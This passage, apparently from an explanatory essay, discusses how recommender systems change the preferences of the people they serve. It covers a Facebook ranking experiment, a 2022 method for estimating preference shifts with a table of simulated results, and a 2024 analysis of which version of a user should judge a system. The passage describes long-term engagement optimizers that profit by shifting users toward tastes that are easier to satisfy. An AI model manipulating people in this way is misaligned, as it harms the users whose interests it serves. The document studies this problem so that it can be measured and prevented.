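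Facebook also ran an experiment, in which Kalimeris and colleagues identified people for whom videos with borderline nudity, which the platform permits, made up more than 25% of recommended videos on average over a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. The treated group saw less of this content than the control group, and the gap grew over time. Their likes, comments and other interactions with content of all kinds rose by up to 2%. The company's summary, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, gives the increase as 2% rather than up to 2%.

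So the system had probably been showing these people more borderline content than was good even for engagement. It's unclear from the experiment how this happened. They may have become more interested in such content for a while and then grown tired of it, or the system may have treated a few curious clicks as a sign of strong interest. Reducing the scores would help in either case.

### Estimating a preference shift in advance

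A developer would ideally know how a filter will change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from old records:

1. Collect the items that past systems offered to each person and the items the person chose.
2. Train a model to infer a person's current preferences from that history, by looking for preferences that would make the next choice likely.
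3. Let the model play the part of the person under a new system. The system offers items, the simulated person chooses one, the choice joins the history, and the inferred preferences move.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with the ones the person had at the start, or with those the person would have developed under random recommendations.

Step 2 requires a rule that links preferences to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this rule can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Carroll and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose items they value more, according to a known formula. In their tests, the estimates remained fairly accurate when the formula was somewhat wrong.

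They tested the method only on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. These users gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy, and the researchers arranged the setting so that a system that planned ahead would profit from moving them. They then scored each system by the total value of the items people chose, using three different sets of preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | System that maximizes the next choice | System that maximizes long-term engagement | Long-term system with a penalty for shifts |
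|---|---|---|---|
| Those the system produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ranking in the top row is exactly reversed in the other two rows. The long-term system is the best of the three when judged by the preferences it produced, but the worst when judged by the preferences users started with, which give its recommendations a slightly negative value. The system that considered only the next choice also shifted users' preferences, though less, so planning ahead was not the only cause of the problem.

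The researchers also checked what a developer would see without access to the true preferences, by training the long-term systems on simulated people and scoring them with the estimated preferences. The penalized system's three scores added up to an estimated 15.15, close to the true total of 15.52. For the system without a penalty, the estimated total was 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. The estimates still ranked the two systems correctly, but they greatly overstated how well the worse one performed.

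### Which self should judge the filter

The three rows of scores disagree because they use different judges. The neighbour's newsletters are a simpler example of the same conflict. In January, he values a month of quiet newsletters at 6 and a month of alarming ones at 4. After a month of receiving alarming newsletters, he values a month of them at 8, while a month of receiving quiet ones changes neither value.

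The quiet newsletters score higher by his January preferences, 6 to 4. If the developer instead scores each policy by the preferences it produces, the alarming newsletters score higher, 8 to 6, assuming that a point means the same under both sets of preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of choosing which preferences to use and finds a serious drawback in each.

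By February the neighbour has read plenty of alarming newsletters and knows what they are like, so the later judgment draws on more experience. But the filter helped shape that judgment. If developers score a system by its users' later judgments, it can do well by making people easier to please, whether or not the change is good for them.

A common compromise is to judge each month by what he wants during that month. Alarming newsletters then score 4 in the first month and 8 in every later one, while quiet ones score 6 throughout. Quiet newsletters score higher over one month, 6 to 4. The two tie at 12 over two months, and alarming newsletters score higher over a year, 92 to 72. A filter that plans over more than two months will therefore choose alarming newsletters, even though he dislikes them at first, because his later enthusiasm raises the total. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender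 systems trained to maximize long-term engagement in effect have this objective, whether or not their designers intended it.

A filter that optimized only for immediate responses would protect the user in this case, but it would cause other problems. For example, it would keep choosing clickbait, which gets a good response at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less. The researchers conclude that no planning period removes every incentive to influence people.

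Judging the filter by his initial self removes the reward for converting him, but it also blocks changes he would welcome. Perhaps he learned from the alarming newsletters that his pension fund was in trouble, and he now values them because they were right. A filter judged by his January self would keep hiding them. The starting date is also arbitrary. If the developer had first measured his preferences in February, after a month of alarming mail, the "initial" self would have been the alarmed one, and the filter would have been rewarded for keeping him alarmed. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

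Serving a person's initial self can even push the person away from it. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that optimizes for his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he was.

The preferences he would have developed without a filter seem a fairer standard, because people's tastes change anyway and this standard excludes only the change the filter caused. He would still prefer quiet newsletters, which he values at 6, if unfiltered mail would have raised his value for alarming ones from 4 to 5, but not if it would have raised it to 7. Nobody can observe which is true, because he did have a filter. A random group of people without one would show the average change, but not his, and the order in which their mail arrived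 would influence them too. The 2022 simulations use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no system, but a feed of randomly chosen items might itself change people.

Change that happens without a filter isn't always good either. Senders of alarming newsletters compete for his attention whether or not he has a filter. If their subject lines would have won him over without one, a filter that had the same effect would meet this standard.

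A developer could treat one of the person's selves as the right judge, such as the well-informed self in Harsanyi's theory, but would have to justify choosing it over the others. Carroll and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by allowing a policy only if every self the person might become rates it at least as highly as having no system. Suppose the neighbour's unfiltered mail contains equal numbers of quiet and alarming newsletters. Featuring more quiet ones would displease the alarmed self, and featuring more alarming ones would displease the January self, so the filter would have to keep the balance unchanged. It could still remove scams, which both selves dislike. The researchers admit that in many cases the only policy that passes this test is doing nothing.

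They also point out that the same numbers can describe very different changes. If the neighbour were learning Portuguese, his value for Portuguese newsletters might rise from 4 to 8 after a month of practice, while his value for English ones stayed at 6. Most people would then readily side with his later self. To treat the two cases differently, a developer would have to know what changed his mind, but his mail program records only what he opened.
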